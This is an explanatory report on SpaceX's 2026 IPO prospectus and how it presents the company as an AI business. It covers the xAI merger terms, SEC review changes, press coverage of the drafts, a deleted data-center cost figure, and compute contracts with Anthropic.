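# SpaceX's 2026 IPO prospectus and its presentation of the company as an AI business

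## How SpaceX became an AI company and filed to go public

SpaceX, formally Space Exploration Technologies Corp., is an American company that launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since February 2026 it has also developed artificial intelligence (AI). Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 and is still its chief executive. In June 2026 SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Most of its revenue came from satellites and rockets. But in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before such a sale, SpaceX estimated that AI made up 93% of the yearly spending it could in principle compete for.

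### The rocket company and the AI company

Launch companies used to discard a rocket after one flight. SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010, and in 2015 it landed the booster, the large lower stage, so that the booster could fly again. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a flight that once cost billions of dollars now costs tens of millions, and since 2023 the company has carried more than 80% of all mass launched to orbit each year. Much of that mass is SpaceX's own. Its Starlink service, which opened to customers in 2020, sells internet access through thousands of small satellites in low orbit and had about 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026. SpaceX is also developing Starship, a much larger rocket that it intends to reuse completely. Starship first flew in 2023, but as of June 2026 it had not yet delivered cargo to orbit, which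 SpaceX expected it to do later that year.

Musk started xAI in 2023, partly out of dislike for OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped to found. Its main product is Grok, which is both a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write) and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI trains Grok in data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. The first is Colossus, and the third, just over the state line in Mississippi, is a $20 billion project. xAI also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, which it bought with its own shares in March 2025. X gives Grok a stream of current posts and a large audience. SpaceX now reports Grok, X and compute (the industry's word for the chips, networks, power and buildings in data centers) together as its "AI segment", so X's revenue counts as AI revenue.

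### From a plan to list to a merger

Musk had refused for years to list SpaceX on a stock exchange, but in December 2025 he confirmed that the company would go public. That month SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told employees that the company was preparing for a possible IPO in 2026, The Space Review reported. Johnsen said the money would go toward flying Starship far more often, putting AI data centers in space, building a Moon base and sending missions to Mars.

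On Friday, January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to one million satellites, according to a news report that skybrian quoted in *SpaceX is acquiring xAI*. They would serve as orbital data centers, carrying AI chips, running on sunlight and shedding their heat by radiation. SpaceX and xAI signed a merger agreement on Saturday, and the merger closed on Monday, February 2. Many outside investors learned the terms in a phone call just before the announcement, according to IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026).

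Accounts of the price conflict. They agree on $1 trillion for SpaceX, but some put xAI at $125 billion, while IFR and Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put it at $250 billion. The contract settles the matter. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), xAI's owners received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and xAI's staff could choose $75.46 in cash instead. xAI had about 3.19 billion shares in issue, which at $75.46 each come to $241 billion. Adding options, share awards and shares that investors had already committed to buy raises the total to about $252 billion. So $250 billion is right. (The lower figure also fails as addition, since the combined company was supposed to be worth $1.25 trillion.)

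Dividing the same two numbers, $75.46 by 0.1433, gives the price of a SpaceX share in the deal, $526.59. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) mistakenly gives that as the price of xAI's shares. SpaceX later split each share into five, so the merger price is equivalent to about $105 for each share the public could buy in June.

None of these were market prices. Musk ran both companies, and xAI's board had a single director. The ratio determined how much of the combined company each group of owners would hold, and xAI's owners received about a fifth. Because Musk controlled both businesses, SpaceX restated its past accounts as though it had always owned xAI and X. The 2025 results in the prospectus therefore include an AI business that SpaceX didn't buy until 2026.

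Musk's stated reason for the merger was electricity. In a post on SpaceX's website, he argued that power supplies on Earth could not meet AI's demand even in the near term, whereas satellites could draw on almost constant sunlight. He estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two to three years. Gerut noted that the post did not mention Grok. Others in the industry doubted the schedule or the whole idea. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said he would be surprised if people moved from land to low orbit, but they also noted that Google was working on a prototype. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it planned to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", about when Musk had estimated that space would already be cheaper than data centers on the ground.

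Many observers at the time had a simpler explanation, which was that xAI needed the money. It was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in, IFR reported, and unlike Google or Meta it had no profitable business to cover the gap. "It can't finance itself," one investor told the magazine, adding that a SpaceX shareholder ought to be furious. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. IFR expected SpaceX to support xAI both from its annual profit, which it put at about $8 billion, and from the proceeds of the IPO. (The $8 billion looks like earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It is not what remains after paying for rockets and satellites.)

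These explanations are compatible, and there is some evidence for each. Johnsen's message put AI data centers in space on SpaceX's list weeks before the merger, so Musk did not simply come up with the idea in February as an excuse. But the orbital plan did not obviously require a merger, since SpaceX regularly launches satellites for paying customers and could have launched xAI's. Musk argues that rockets, satellite factories and AI work better in a single company, and he may be right. The merger also gave xAI a claim on SpaceX's cash and on its ability to sell shares, which it could not have had as a customer. Musk's companies were already putting money into xAI. SpaceX invested $2 billion in July 2025, and Tesla, Musk's car company, invested another $2 billion in January 2026.

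### How the listing worked

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, by filing a Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, presents its accounts, explains how the company plans to use the money and gives a long list of "risk factors". The law requires that list, and lawyers write it with lawsuits in mind, because an investor has a weaker case over a danger that the company disclosed. SEC staff comment on drafts, and the company revises them. The staff check whether the company has told investors what the rules require but do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and every prospectus carries a notice to that effect on its cover.

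Companies may submit early drafts in private to settle the SEC's questions before competitors and the press see anything. They must publish the S-1 and the drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the presentations where they pitch the shares to investors.

SpaceX confidentially submitted the first draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on March 30, and Fortune (2026) and others reported the filing on April 1. The cover left the price, the number of shares and the stock exchange blank. It listed industry code 7370, which the SEC uses for computer programming and data processing; rockets and spacecraft have a different code. This is a minor detail, and a company with several businesses has to pick one code, but SpaceX chose this one only eight weeks after acquiring xAI.

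SpaceX submitted a second confidential draft on May 7 and published the S-1 on May 20, still without the main terms. Its first amended *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) again left the number of shares blank. The second amendment, on June 3, listed 555,555,555 shares at $135 each.

A single price at that stage is unusual. Companies normally publish a range, then use the roadshow to find out where demand lies, inside the range or outside it. SpaceX's March draft had left space for a range, but the company named a price of $135 on June 3 and announced the start of the roadshow on June 4. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed that price on June 11. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which legally allowed the sale to go ahead. Trading began on Nasdaq on June 12 under the symbol SPCX.

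The offering raised $75 billion at $135 a share. The previous record was the $25.6 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026). The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, also exercised their full option to buy 83,333,333 more shares, which brought the proceeds to about $85.7 billion by the time the offering closed on June 15.

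At $135 a share, SpaceX as a whole was valued at about $1.77 trillion. That is based on the roughly 7.38 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares it expected to have after the sale, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. The new investors paid 28% more per share than the price in the February merger, and their $75 billion bought a little over 4% of the company. Musk kept about 82% of the voting power through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

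The $1.77 trillion valuation is the $135 share price that SpaceX and its bankers chose, multiplied by some 13 billion shares. The public bought about 4% of the company. The sale is some evidence for the valuation because it shows that enough investors would buy that stake at $135, but it does not show which part of the business they thought they were paying for.

### Two claims about the company

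Commentators filled that gap with two claims, one about where the money for AI comes from and one about what justifies the price.

According to the first, Starlink and the launch business pay for the AI expansion. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* called Starlink the "financial engine" of the strategy, and the newsletter article *xAI Blasts Off* described the merger's most direct effect as giving xAI access to capital on the strength of its parent's revenue. Starlink's customers might cover the cost of the AI data centers month by month, or Starlink's earnings might make lenders and shareholders willing to cover it. The difference matters to anyone who bought shares in June. An early sign that outside money would play a part came one month after the merger, when SpaceX signed a bridge loan, a short-term loan to last until longer-term funding arrives. Telling which version is right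 requires comparing what launch and Starlink earn, after their own investment, with what the AI segment spends.

The other claim is that the valuation rests on data centers in orbit. FinTech Weekly called the AI and orbital data center thesis "central to the valuation" in April. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet* made a similar argument in June but also tied the price to routine Starship flights. Fortune (2026) had tied the justification to even more distant goals, human colonies on Mars and data centers on the Moon.

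The claim that SpaceX's valuation "rests on" orbital data centers can mean that the company relied on them to pitch its shares, and the text of the prospectus is good evidence about that. It can also mean, much more strongly, that no reasonable estimate reaches $1.77 trillion without them. Testing that requires valuing each business separately. Starship complicates the test because SpaceX also plans to use the rocket for its next generation of Starlink satellites, so an estimate could depend heavily on Starship and hardly at all on computing in space.

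## What the press reported in April 2026 from the confidential filing

Most of what the public heard about the filing in April 2026 came from unnamed sources or from excerpts of a document that few people could read. Reuters saw more of it than other outlets did, but still worked from "more than 100 pages of excerpts", according to its *Inside SpaceX's IPO* (2026), published at the end of the month. Such reports can be accurate and still mislead, because readers cannot see what the excerpts leave out. The drafts are now public, so anyone can compare the April reports with the March 30 version.

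### The price and the vision behind it

Bloomberg broke the news on April 1 that SpaceX had filed confidentially for an IPO. The article cited "people familiar with the matter" for the filing, a June listing, a valuation above $1.75 trillion and five leading banks. Bloomberg's headline, *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026), used "Said to" to indicate unnamed sources. Fortune carried the same article without those words in the headline, as *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026).

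The sources were right about nearly everything that can be checked, and they evidently knew things that were not in the draft, such as the target valuation and the names of the banks. Their information on the share structure was out of date, since Bloomberg reported that SpaceX was "considering" two classes of shares when the draft already set out both classes and their voting rights. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), published on May 20, gave the filing date as April 1, the day of Bloomberg's report, instead of March 30.

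Bloomberg's article included an estimate from its research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, that rockets and Starlink would bring in almost $20 billion in 2026 and xAI less than $1 billion, or at most about 5% of the total. In the draft, AI accounts for $3.2 billion, or 17%, of 2025 revenue. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because SpaceX's AI segment includes X.

The Bloomberg report did not explain why SpaceX should be worth $1.75 trillion. The next day, Fortune offered the "grand vision" of Mars colonies and lunar data centers as an explanation in its technology newsletter. The newsletter's writer, Alexei Oreskovic, acknowledged that the filing was confidential and that how the company's parts fit together was "anyone's guess". He saw buying the shares as a bet on Musk.

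The newsletter's guess about the filing was partly right. SpaceX discusses the Moon and Mars in the draft, and Reuters later reported that one milestone in Musk's pay package was settling a million people on Mars. But SpaceX gave no separate figure for either place in its market estimate. It also explained how its businesses would fit together. Its rockets would launch AI satellites into orbit around Earth, and Starlink would connect them to users. The newsletter had implied that the data centers would be on the Moon.

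### Grok subscriptions for the banks

On April 3 The New York Times reported that Musk was making firms buy Grok subscriptions if they wanted to work on the IPO. The requirement covered "banks, law firms, auditors and other advisers", according to the passage quoted by Brodkin (2026), in *Elon Musk insists banks working on SpaceX IPO must buy Grok subscriptions*. Four people told the newspaper about the requirement, TechSpot noted, and three of them said that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars and had begun building Grok into their computer systems. MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs* added that Musk had reportedly told the banks to advertise on X as well. (The headline is wrong about who had to buy. The story concerned advisers, not investors.)

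Four of the five lead banks declined to comment on the story to Reuters. The fifth bank, Musk and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

The draft does not show how much the banks' Grok subscriptions add to revenue, because its accounts stop in December 2025 and combine Grok's revenue with X's. If each of the five lead banks paid $50 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total of $250 million would be about 8% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue, but at least a quarter of what Bloomberg Intelligence expected xAI to bring in during 2026. Although that revenue would be real, it would be poor evidence that businesses want Grok, because a bank hoping to earn fees from the largest IPO in history has another reason to subscribe.

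### The warning about orbital data centers

Reuters began publishing the text of the filing on April 21. *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted a warning that SpaceX's plans for orbital computing, and for industry on the Moon and beyond, involved "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters called the warning far more cautious than the vision Musk had been presenting in public.

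Musk had not been cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January, he called AI data centers in space "a no-brainer" and said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. When he announced the merger in February, he repeated that prediction and said that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale", a line Condon and O'Brien used as their title. Days later, he predicted that in five years SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity into space each year than the cumulative total on Earth (Fortune, 2026). He thought this would take about 10,000 launches a year, or more than one an hour. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025.

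Other outlets repeated the contrast from Reuters in stronger terms. Gizmodo's *Trillion-Dollar Flip-Flop?* said SpaceX had "fessed up". Gizmodo had not been able to see the filing, and it acknowledged that a more cautious tone was unsurprising in a document meant partly to disclose risks.

Reuters correctly quoted SpaceX's warning that orbital data centers "may not achieve commercial viability," but the warning is very weak evidence of whether SpaceX expected them to work. The law requires such warnings and they help in lawsuits, so SpaceX would have included this one whether it thought the data centers were unlikely or nearly certain to work. The same list warns of launch failures, though SpaceX's Falcon rockets succeed more than 99% of the time. Musk can also predict success without contradicting his lawyers' warning that the plan might fail.

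Reuters also narrowed the scope of one quotation. It reported that future orbital data centers would operate "in the harsh and unpredictable environment of space" and could malfunction or fail. In the draft, SpaceX applied those words to all of its satellites and rockets, including the Starlink satellites that already serve millions of customers. Gizmodo repeated the narrower version.

The April 21 report left out SpaceX's confident claims elsewhere in the draft. In the draft's opening summary, SpaceX called itself the only company able to build orbital computing at scale and wrote that it had "already solved the hardest part" of developing the satellites. Gizmodo contrasted the filing with SpaceX's January application to the Federal Communications Commission, which described a million satellites as a first step toward a "Kardashev Type II civilization", one that uses the full power of its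 star. But the draft also includes that ambition and defines the term in its glossary.

Musk's launch numbers are also consistent with the draft. SpaceX estimated in the draft that adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would mean carrying about a million metric tons to orbit. That comes to 10,000 launches a year at 100 tons each, roughly what SpaceX is designing the next version of Starship to carry.

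Musk had given a date by which space would be the cheapest option. In the part of the summary promoting orbital data centers, SpaceX gave no date and wrote only that they could "eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time". This suggests that SpaceX, or its lawyers, did not want to defend Musk's timetable in a document that investors could sue over. The evidence is modest, but it is better than a standard warning in the risk factors, because nothing obliged the company to sound gloomy in a promotional passage.

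### How SpaceX became "AI-first"

On April 23, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) that SpaceX put its total addressable market, the yearly spending it could compete for, at $28.5 trillion. AI made up $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion in AI for businesses. Reuters pointed out that such a figure is neither a forecast nor a valuation, and that companies going public often produce enormous ones. Uber, for example, claimed a $5.7 trillion market in 2019.

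All three SpaceX figures match the draft. Reuters did not mention the $2.4 trillion that SpaceX assigned to AI infrastructure, the category closest to data centers on the ground or in orbit. That omission matters for the claim that orbital data centers justify the price, since most of the AI market in SpaceX's estimate was for software that businesses would use. (Reuters later described $28.5 trillion as more than the GDP of the United States, which is wrong. American GDP passed $29 trillion in 2024.)

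The same article quoted an unnamed person familiar with SpaceX's finances, who said that anyone who valued "the businesses that I can actually see" would not come close to the likely market price. In this person's opinion, the price depended on businesses that did not exist yet. The person did not single out data centers in orbit, and these businesses could include a much larger Starlink.

The next day, Reuters made the fullest argument that Starlink was paying for AI, in *Musk Pivots SpaceX to AI Using Starlink's Earnings* (2026). Starlink's operating profit had doubled to $4.42 billion in 2025, easily covering the rocket business's loss. Reuters wrote that this had emboldened Musk to remake SpaceX "as an AI-first company". AI accounted for 61% of the year's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and satellites) and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

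Reuters compared SpaceX with two of its intended competitors, Alphabet and Microsoft, which can pay for data centers out of their very large cash flows. SpaceX's capital expenditure exceeded its revenue by about $2 billion, so Reuters likened its finances to those of a late-stage startup and thought it might need to raise money again within a few years. Analysts estimated that the constellation of a million satellites could cost trillions of dollars. SpaceX had also agreed either to buy Cursor, an AI coding company, for about $60 billion or to pay it roughly $10 billion for a collaboration.

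Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, told Reuters that IPO buyers would be "paying upfront for a transformation" that had yet to show up clearly in the numbers. He thought SpaceX could manage the strain if AI revenue arrived on schedule, but that the danger would be much greater if Starlink's growth slowed or AI spending kept rising faster than the income from it.

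Reuters made only one evident error in reporting the filing's figures. It wrote that capital expenditure had "more than doubled" in 2025, but the filing shows a rise of 86%, from $11.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Spending on AI alone did more than double, from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion.

Those accounts give less support to the larger claim, that SpaceX was "bankrolling" AI with revenue from rockets and satellites. They combine businesses that were separate companies in 2025. xAI raised its own money that year, with the known exception of $2 billion that SpaceX invested in July. Reuters also left out that, according to SpaceX, the combined businesses took in $26.4 billion from financing in 2025, mostly by selling shares and borrowing, and $6.8 billion from their operations. Starlink's profits may have helped persuade investors and lenders to provide that money. But outside money on this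 scale fits Reuters' startup comparison much better than it fits the idea that Starlink was funding the AI business.

The phrase "AI-first" came from a journalist describing what Musk was doing. On April 29, Reuters wrote that the filing itself "recasts the company" as a future power in AI, with rockets and satellites second. *SpaceX S-1 Centers IPO on AI Ambitions*, from the news summary site Particle.news, combined the two phrases, saying the filing "recasts SpaceX as an AI-first business", which a reader could easily take for SpaceX's own language. In the draft's summary, SpaceX called its culture "engineering-first", described xAI as "an integral pillar" of the company and discussed AI after space and connectivity.

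The phrase fairly describes SpaceX's spending and where it expected to find customers, but it poorly describes the company as a whole, which got 83% of its revenue from its other businesses.

Reuters' account of the AI business also soon became outdated. On April 23 it named Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as one of two companies dominating the business AI market that SpaceX wanted to enter. When the filing became public four weeks later, Axios highlighted a contract under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. A full year at that rate would be $15 billion, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

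## How the filing changed under review by the SEC

The draft that reporters quoted in April was the first of five versions SpaceX had produced by early June. A second draft followed on May 7, the public S-1 on May 20 and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the amendment with the $135 price, followed on June 3. SpaceX made its case for AI in the summary at the front of the document, and comparing the summaries shows which parts it kept, qualified or dropped.

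SEC staff sent their first comment letter on April 24, between the two confidential drafts. It contained 56 comments, according to *Post-mortem*, an analysis of the correspondence by Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026). The average first letter in a recent Deloitte sample of 50 IPOs had 22 comments, and the longest had 45. But SpaceX combines rockets, an internet service, an AI developer and a social network, and other complicated companies have received about as many comments or more. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase got 55 and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba got 86. The review took four rounds, which is normal. The SEC released the letters on July 13, a month after trading began, so investors who bought shares at $135 could not have read them first.

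### What happened to the AI claims

| Passage in the summary | March 30 | May 7 | June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the orbital system | "potentially millions of satellites" | Same | Same |
| Who can build it | SpaceX is "the only company capable" of doing so at scale | Same | Same |
| Technical progress | Hardest part solved; "all the key technical challenges" accomplished | Hardest part solved; "the key technical challenges" accomplished | Same as May 7 |
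| Start of deployment | No date | No date | "as early as 2028" |
| Future cost of AI output | "the lowest cost per token" | "a meaningfully lower overall cost per token" | Same as May 7 |
| Data center construction cost | $2.7 million per megawatt, against a benchmark of $12.3 million | "considerably lower than industry benchmarks" | Same as May 7 |
| Total addressable market | $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI | Same | Same |
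| Monthly users of Grok's AI features | No figure | No figure | 117 million |

The boldest claims about orbit changed little during nine weeks of SEC review. The public S-1 still referred to millions of satellites, as Swift (2026) reported the day after it appeared, in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. The "only company capable" line was also still in the filing on June 3, though that doesn't mean the SEC agreed with it. Its survival is odd because SpaceX included it in a list of "industry-defining achievements and historic milestones". Every other item on the list has a year, such as 2012 for the first private docking with the International Space Station. This one has none because SpaceX has not built an orbital data center.

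SpaceX's only edit to its technical claims was to remove the word "all". In March, it wrote that it alone had accomplished "all the key technical challenges" in turning its internet satellites into AI satellites, but two sentences later it wrote that "significant work remains". Removing "all" makes the contradiction slightly less obvious but hardly changes the meaning.

The start date, by contrast, made the orbital plan more definite. SpaceX may have added it because Musk had been giving dates in public since January while the summary gave none. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) noted that in earlier IPOs, including Google's and Groupon's, the SEC had scrutinized public statements that went beyond the prospectus or seemed inconsistent with it. A date would bring the document closer to Musk's statements. It would also commit SpaceX to little, because "as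 early as 2028" rules out only an earlier start.

SpaceX made larger changes to its reasons for going to orbit. Both confidential drafts said that electricity generation had been "largely stagnant outside of China". By June 3, SpaceX had replaced this claim with growth rates. American generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast in the later period. The new passage is more precise but supports the argument less, because it shows American generation growing again.

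The cost argument also changed. In March, SpaceX expected to reach the lowest cost per token (a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) because it would control its own buildings, hardware and software. In May, it expected only a "meaningfully lower" cost, which it would achieve with its own chips and with satellites whose solar panels would make the marginal cost of energy "minimal". (Marginal cost leaves out the expense of building and launching the panels.) The May prediction was weaker but depended more on orbit. This is decent evidence for the weaker version of the claim that the valuation rests on orbital data centers, which is that SpaceX's pitch to investors rested on them.

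The plan for the chips was also less certain than it had first appeared. SpaceX hopes to make them through Terafab, a project with Tesla that aims in the long term to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, about a thousand times the capacity SpaceX was running in Memphis. By June 3, SpaceX had added that it and Tesla had agreed only on a "general framework", and that timelines, milestones and capital expenditure had "not yet been determined". Musk runs both companies, which gave investors an extra reason to want to know how much they had agreed.

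SpaceX did not change its market estimate of $28.5 trillion, but it documented its sources better. In March it named the organizations behind its industry data, and in May it added the titles and dates of their reports. The entry for the World Economic Forum was an article the forum had published by Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud, a startup that is itself trying to build data centers in orbit. The list covers industry data throughout the prospectus, so Johnston's article may not have been a source for that estimate.

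### Which changes the SEC asked for

In May, Usvyatsky and McKenna tried to guess the staff's concerns by comparing the March draft with the public S-1. When the letters came out, they checked their guesses and found staff comments that matched the changes in five areas: monthly active users, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of property and equipment, and tax. Orbital data centers are not on that list, except to the extent that the risk factors cover them.

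SEC staff repeatedly questioned how SpaceX presented monthly active users and other measures of its performance. In March, SpaceX had described Grok and X as "integrated AI platforms" with more than 550 million monthly users at the end of 2025. By June 3, it had lowered that figure to about 520 million and gave 550 million as the figure for March 2026. It also disclosed how many of these people used Grok's AI features, which is probably the most useful new fact about the AI business to come from the comments on monthly users. That number grew 31% in three months, from 89 million in December to 117 million in March, but nearly four-fifths of the platforms' monthly users in March did not use the AI features.

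The useful life of an asset is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost. If SpaceX bought $12 billion of chips, it would record an expense of $2 billion a year if it expected them to last six years, or $3 billion a year if it expected four. National Law Review noted that the revisions involved AI-related assets in particular. The revisions can therefore change the AI segment's operating loss without changing the cash it spends. They do not affect Segment Adjusted EBITDA, SpaceX's preferred measure of earnings, because it excludes depreciation.

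Usvyatsky and McKenna also discussed whether SpaceX should have reported its AI segment in more detail. In the June 3 summary, SpaceX still gave a single first-quarter revenue figure, $818 million, for Grok, X and computing combined.

SpaceX made some changes that needed no prompting from the SEC, such as adding its first-quarter results, Intel's decision to join Terafab in April and Starship's twelfth test flight in May. It also renamed its second Memphis data center, called MACROHARD in March, to COLOSSUS II.

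Other changes are harder to attribute to the SEC. In March, SpaceX wrote that Grok had reached the frontier "across a broad range of challenging benchmarks", including mathematics and coding, in under two years from the company's founding. In the May 7 draft, it claimed this for only one test of scientific reasoning, GPQA Diamond, and counted two years from the release of the first Grok model. It also stated that it had not commissioned any of the reports it cited. SEC staff routinely ask companies to support claims of being first or best and to say whether they paid for research, so these edits look like replies to the April letter. But securities lawyers expect those questions and may have made the edits before anyone asked.

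SpaceX also added a breakdown of capital expenditure to the passage on its results, which in March had covered revenue and losses but not capital spending. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in the first quarter, about three-quarters of the company's total and more than nine times the segment's revenue. Whether or not the SEC prompted the addition, someone reading only the summary would now see the scale of AI spending.

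National Law Review warned in June that comparing drafts cannot show with certainty which changes the SEC prompted. The letters help identify them. A comparison can also miss passages that the staff challenged, because some comments led to no change, as Usvyatsky and McKenna point out. In those cases, the staff may have accepted SpaceX's explanation.

### The deleted construction cost

In the March draft, SpaceX put its "data center construction costs" at $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters of what is now Colossus II. It compared this with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million and called the difference an "over four-fold improvement". SpaceX had removed both numbers by May 7.

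The deletion attracted attention because the number seemed to imply a fast return on SpaceX's AI infrastructure spending. PitchBook, a data company owned by Morningstar, combined it with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic had agreed to pay for computing and concluded that SpaceX could recoup the spending "in under a month". Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported this conclusion under a headline that called the business a "cash cow".

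At $2.7 million per megawatt, one monthly payment of $1.25 billion would cover the cost of a data center of up to 463 megawatts. Even at that price, it would not cover everything SpaceX had built. The two Memphis sites had about 1,000 megawatts by May, which would have cost $2.7 billion, or a little over two months of payments.

The much bigger problem is that the $2.7 million almost certainly leaves out the chips. SpaceX called it a "construction" cost, which in the data center industry normally covers the building and its electrical and cooling equipment. The same part of the March draft listed "data center construction cost" and "power infrastructure cost" separately, so the figure may not include the power supply either.

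The accounts also suggest that $2.7 million per megawatt did not cover all the costs. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a total of about $26 billion. At $2.7 million per megawatt, that would have bought more than 9,600 megawatts, but SpaceX had about 1,000.

Dividing $26 billion by 1,000 megawatts gives a rough cost of $26 million per megawatt, nearly ten times the deleted figure of $2.7 million. Some of the money went into capacity that was not yet running, which makes the estimate too high, while any chips that xAI leased instead of buying would make it too low. Neither adjustment is likely to bring the estimate close to the deleted figure.

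A cost ten times higher makes the payback period ten times longer, however much capacity Anthropic rents. For 463 megawatts, the period rises from one month to nearly ten, assuming SpaceX could put the whole payment toward its investment. It also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest, so the actual payback would take longer. Ten months would still be an excellent result if the contract lasted, but the shorter payback PitchBook inferred was for a building without its computers.

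It is less clear why SpaceX deleted the figures. The timing fits a request from the SEC, since SpaceX submitted the new version 13 days after the first letter. The deletion also fits a broader cleanup of comparisons, because the same draft dropped the claim that SpaceX had built the site eight times faster than the industry benchmark. But SpaceX kept the numbers behind that claim (91 days against about two years), so readers could still calculate the ratio, whereas it removed the numbers for the construction cost. The reason may have been commercial, since customers who know what a supplier's data centers cost can bargain harder.

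A wish to hide the number from the public is one of the weaker explanations for the deletion, because SpaceX knew it would have to publish its drafts before the roadshow. PitchBook found the figure in those drafts. The deletion did change SpaceX's legal exposure. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration statement that is in force when they buy, and by then the cost comparison was no longer in it. So the drafts are good evidence that SpaceX did not want to vouch for these numbers when it sold its shares. They don't show whether the number was wrong, the comparison was unfair or the figure was too useful to customers.

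### What outside investors wanted disclosed

Unions with an interest in their members' pensions began writing to the SEC before the filing was public, so they had to rely largely on press reports. In a letter, the teachers' union AFT (2026) cited the past conduct of SpaceX's officers and board and asked the agency to examine whether the company would disclose everything material and treat investors fairly.

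The communications workers' union CWA (2026) was more specific, but it focused on Starlink. It wanted SpaceX to warn investors that the company could lose government broadband subsidies if Starlink proved too slow, as it did in 2022 when the Federal Communications Commission withdrew $885 million. If Starlink is funding SpaceX's AI work, such a loss would affect that work, but only slightly. The $885 million would have been spread over ten years, and one year's share is less than 1% of Starlink's 2025 revenue.

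SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked why SpaceX had not reported an impairment test for xAI. In such a test, a company checks whether its assets are still worth the value in its accounts and writes them down if they are not. According to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group was waiting for the SEC's letters to find out whether the staff had asked about this. SOC warned that nothing would discourage future IPOs more than losses from bad news that the SEC had known about but investors had not.

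The question about impairment was reasonable for a business that had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. But an impairment test could not have shown whether SpaceX paid too much for xAI. Musk controlled both companies, and under American accounting rules a business that moves between companies with the same controlling owner keeps its old book values. SpaceX therefore never recorded the $250 billion price as an asset that it might have to write down. A test would have compared xAI's data centers and other assets with their earlier, much lower book values. Usvyatsky and McKenna matched a staff comment to a change in the text in five areas, and impairment was not one of them.

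The public S-1 gave investors who were worried about Grok's conduct some information about the chatbot's legal and regulatory risks. Swift called these "unvarnished disclosures" and considered the document one of the best views yet into the legal problems of running a leading AI system, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not gone public. But risk factors are a poor substitute for a safety record, because SEC rules don't require a company to count the times its chatbot has caused harm.

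## What the contracts to rent out computers show

After submitting the March draft, SpaceX signed AI contracts with Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. Both customers agreed to rent computing capacity in SpaceX's data centers on the ground, not to use Grok. The contracts would bring in about $74 billion by the middle of 2029 if both ran to the end, but either side could leave at a few months' notice, so the customers had firmly committed to much less.

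### Anthropic and the 90-day exit

On May 6, Anthropic announced its deal to rent all the capacity of the first Colossus data center, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models). The announcement gave no price or duration, as the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Verdict reported that Anthropic soon extended the deal to Colossus II.

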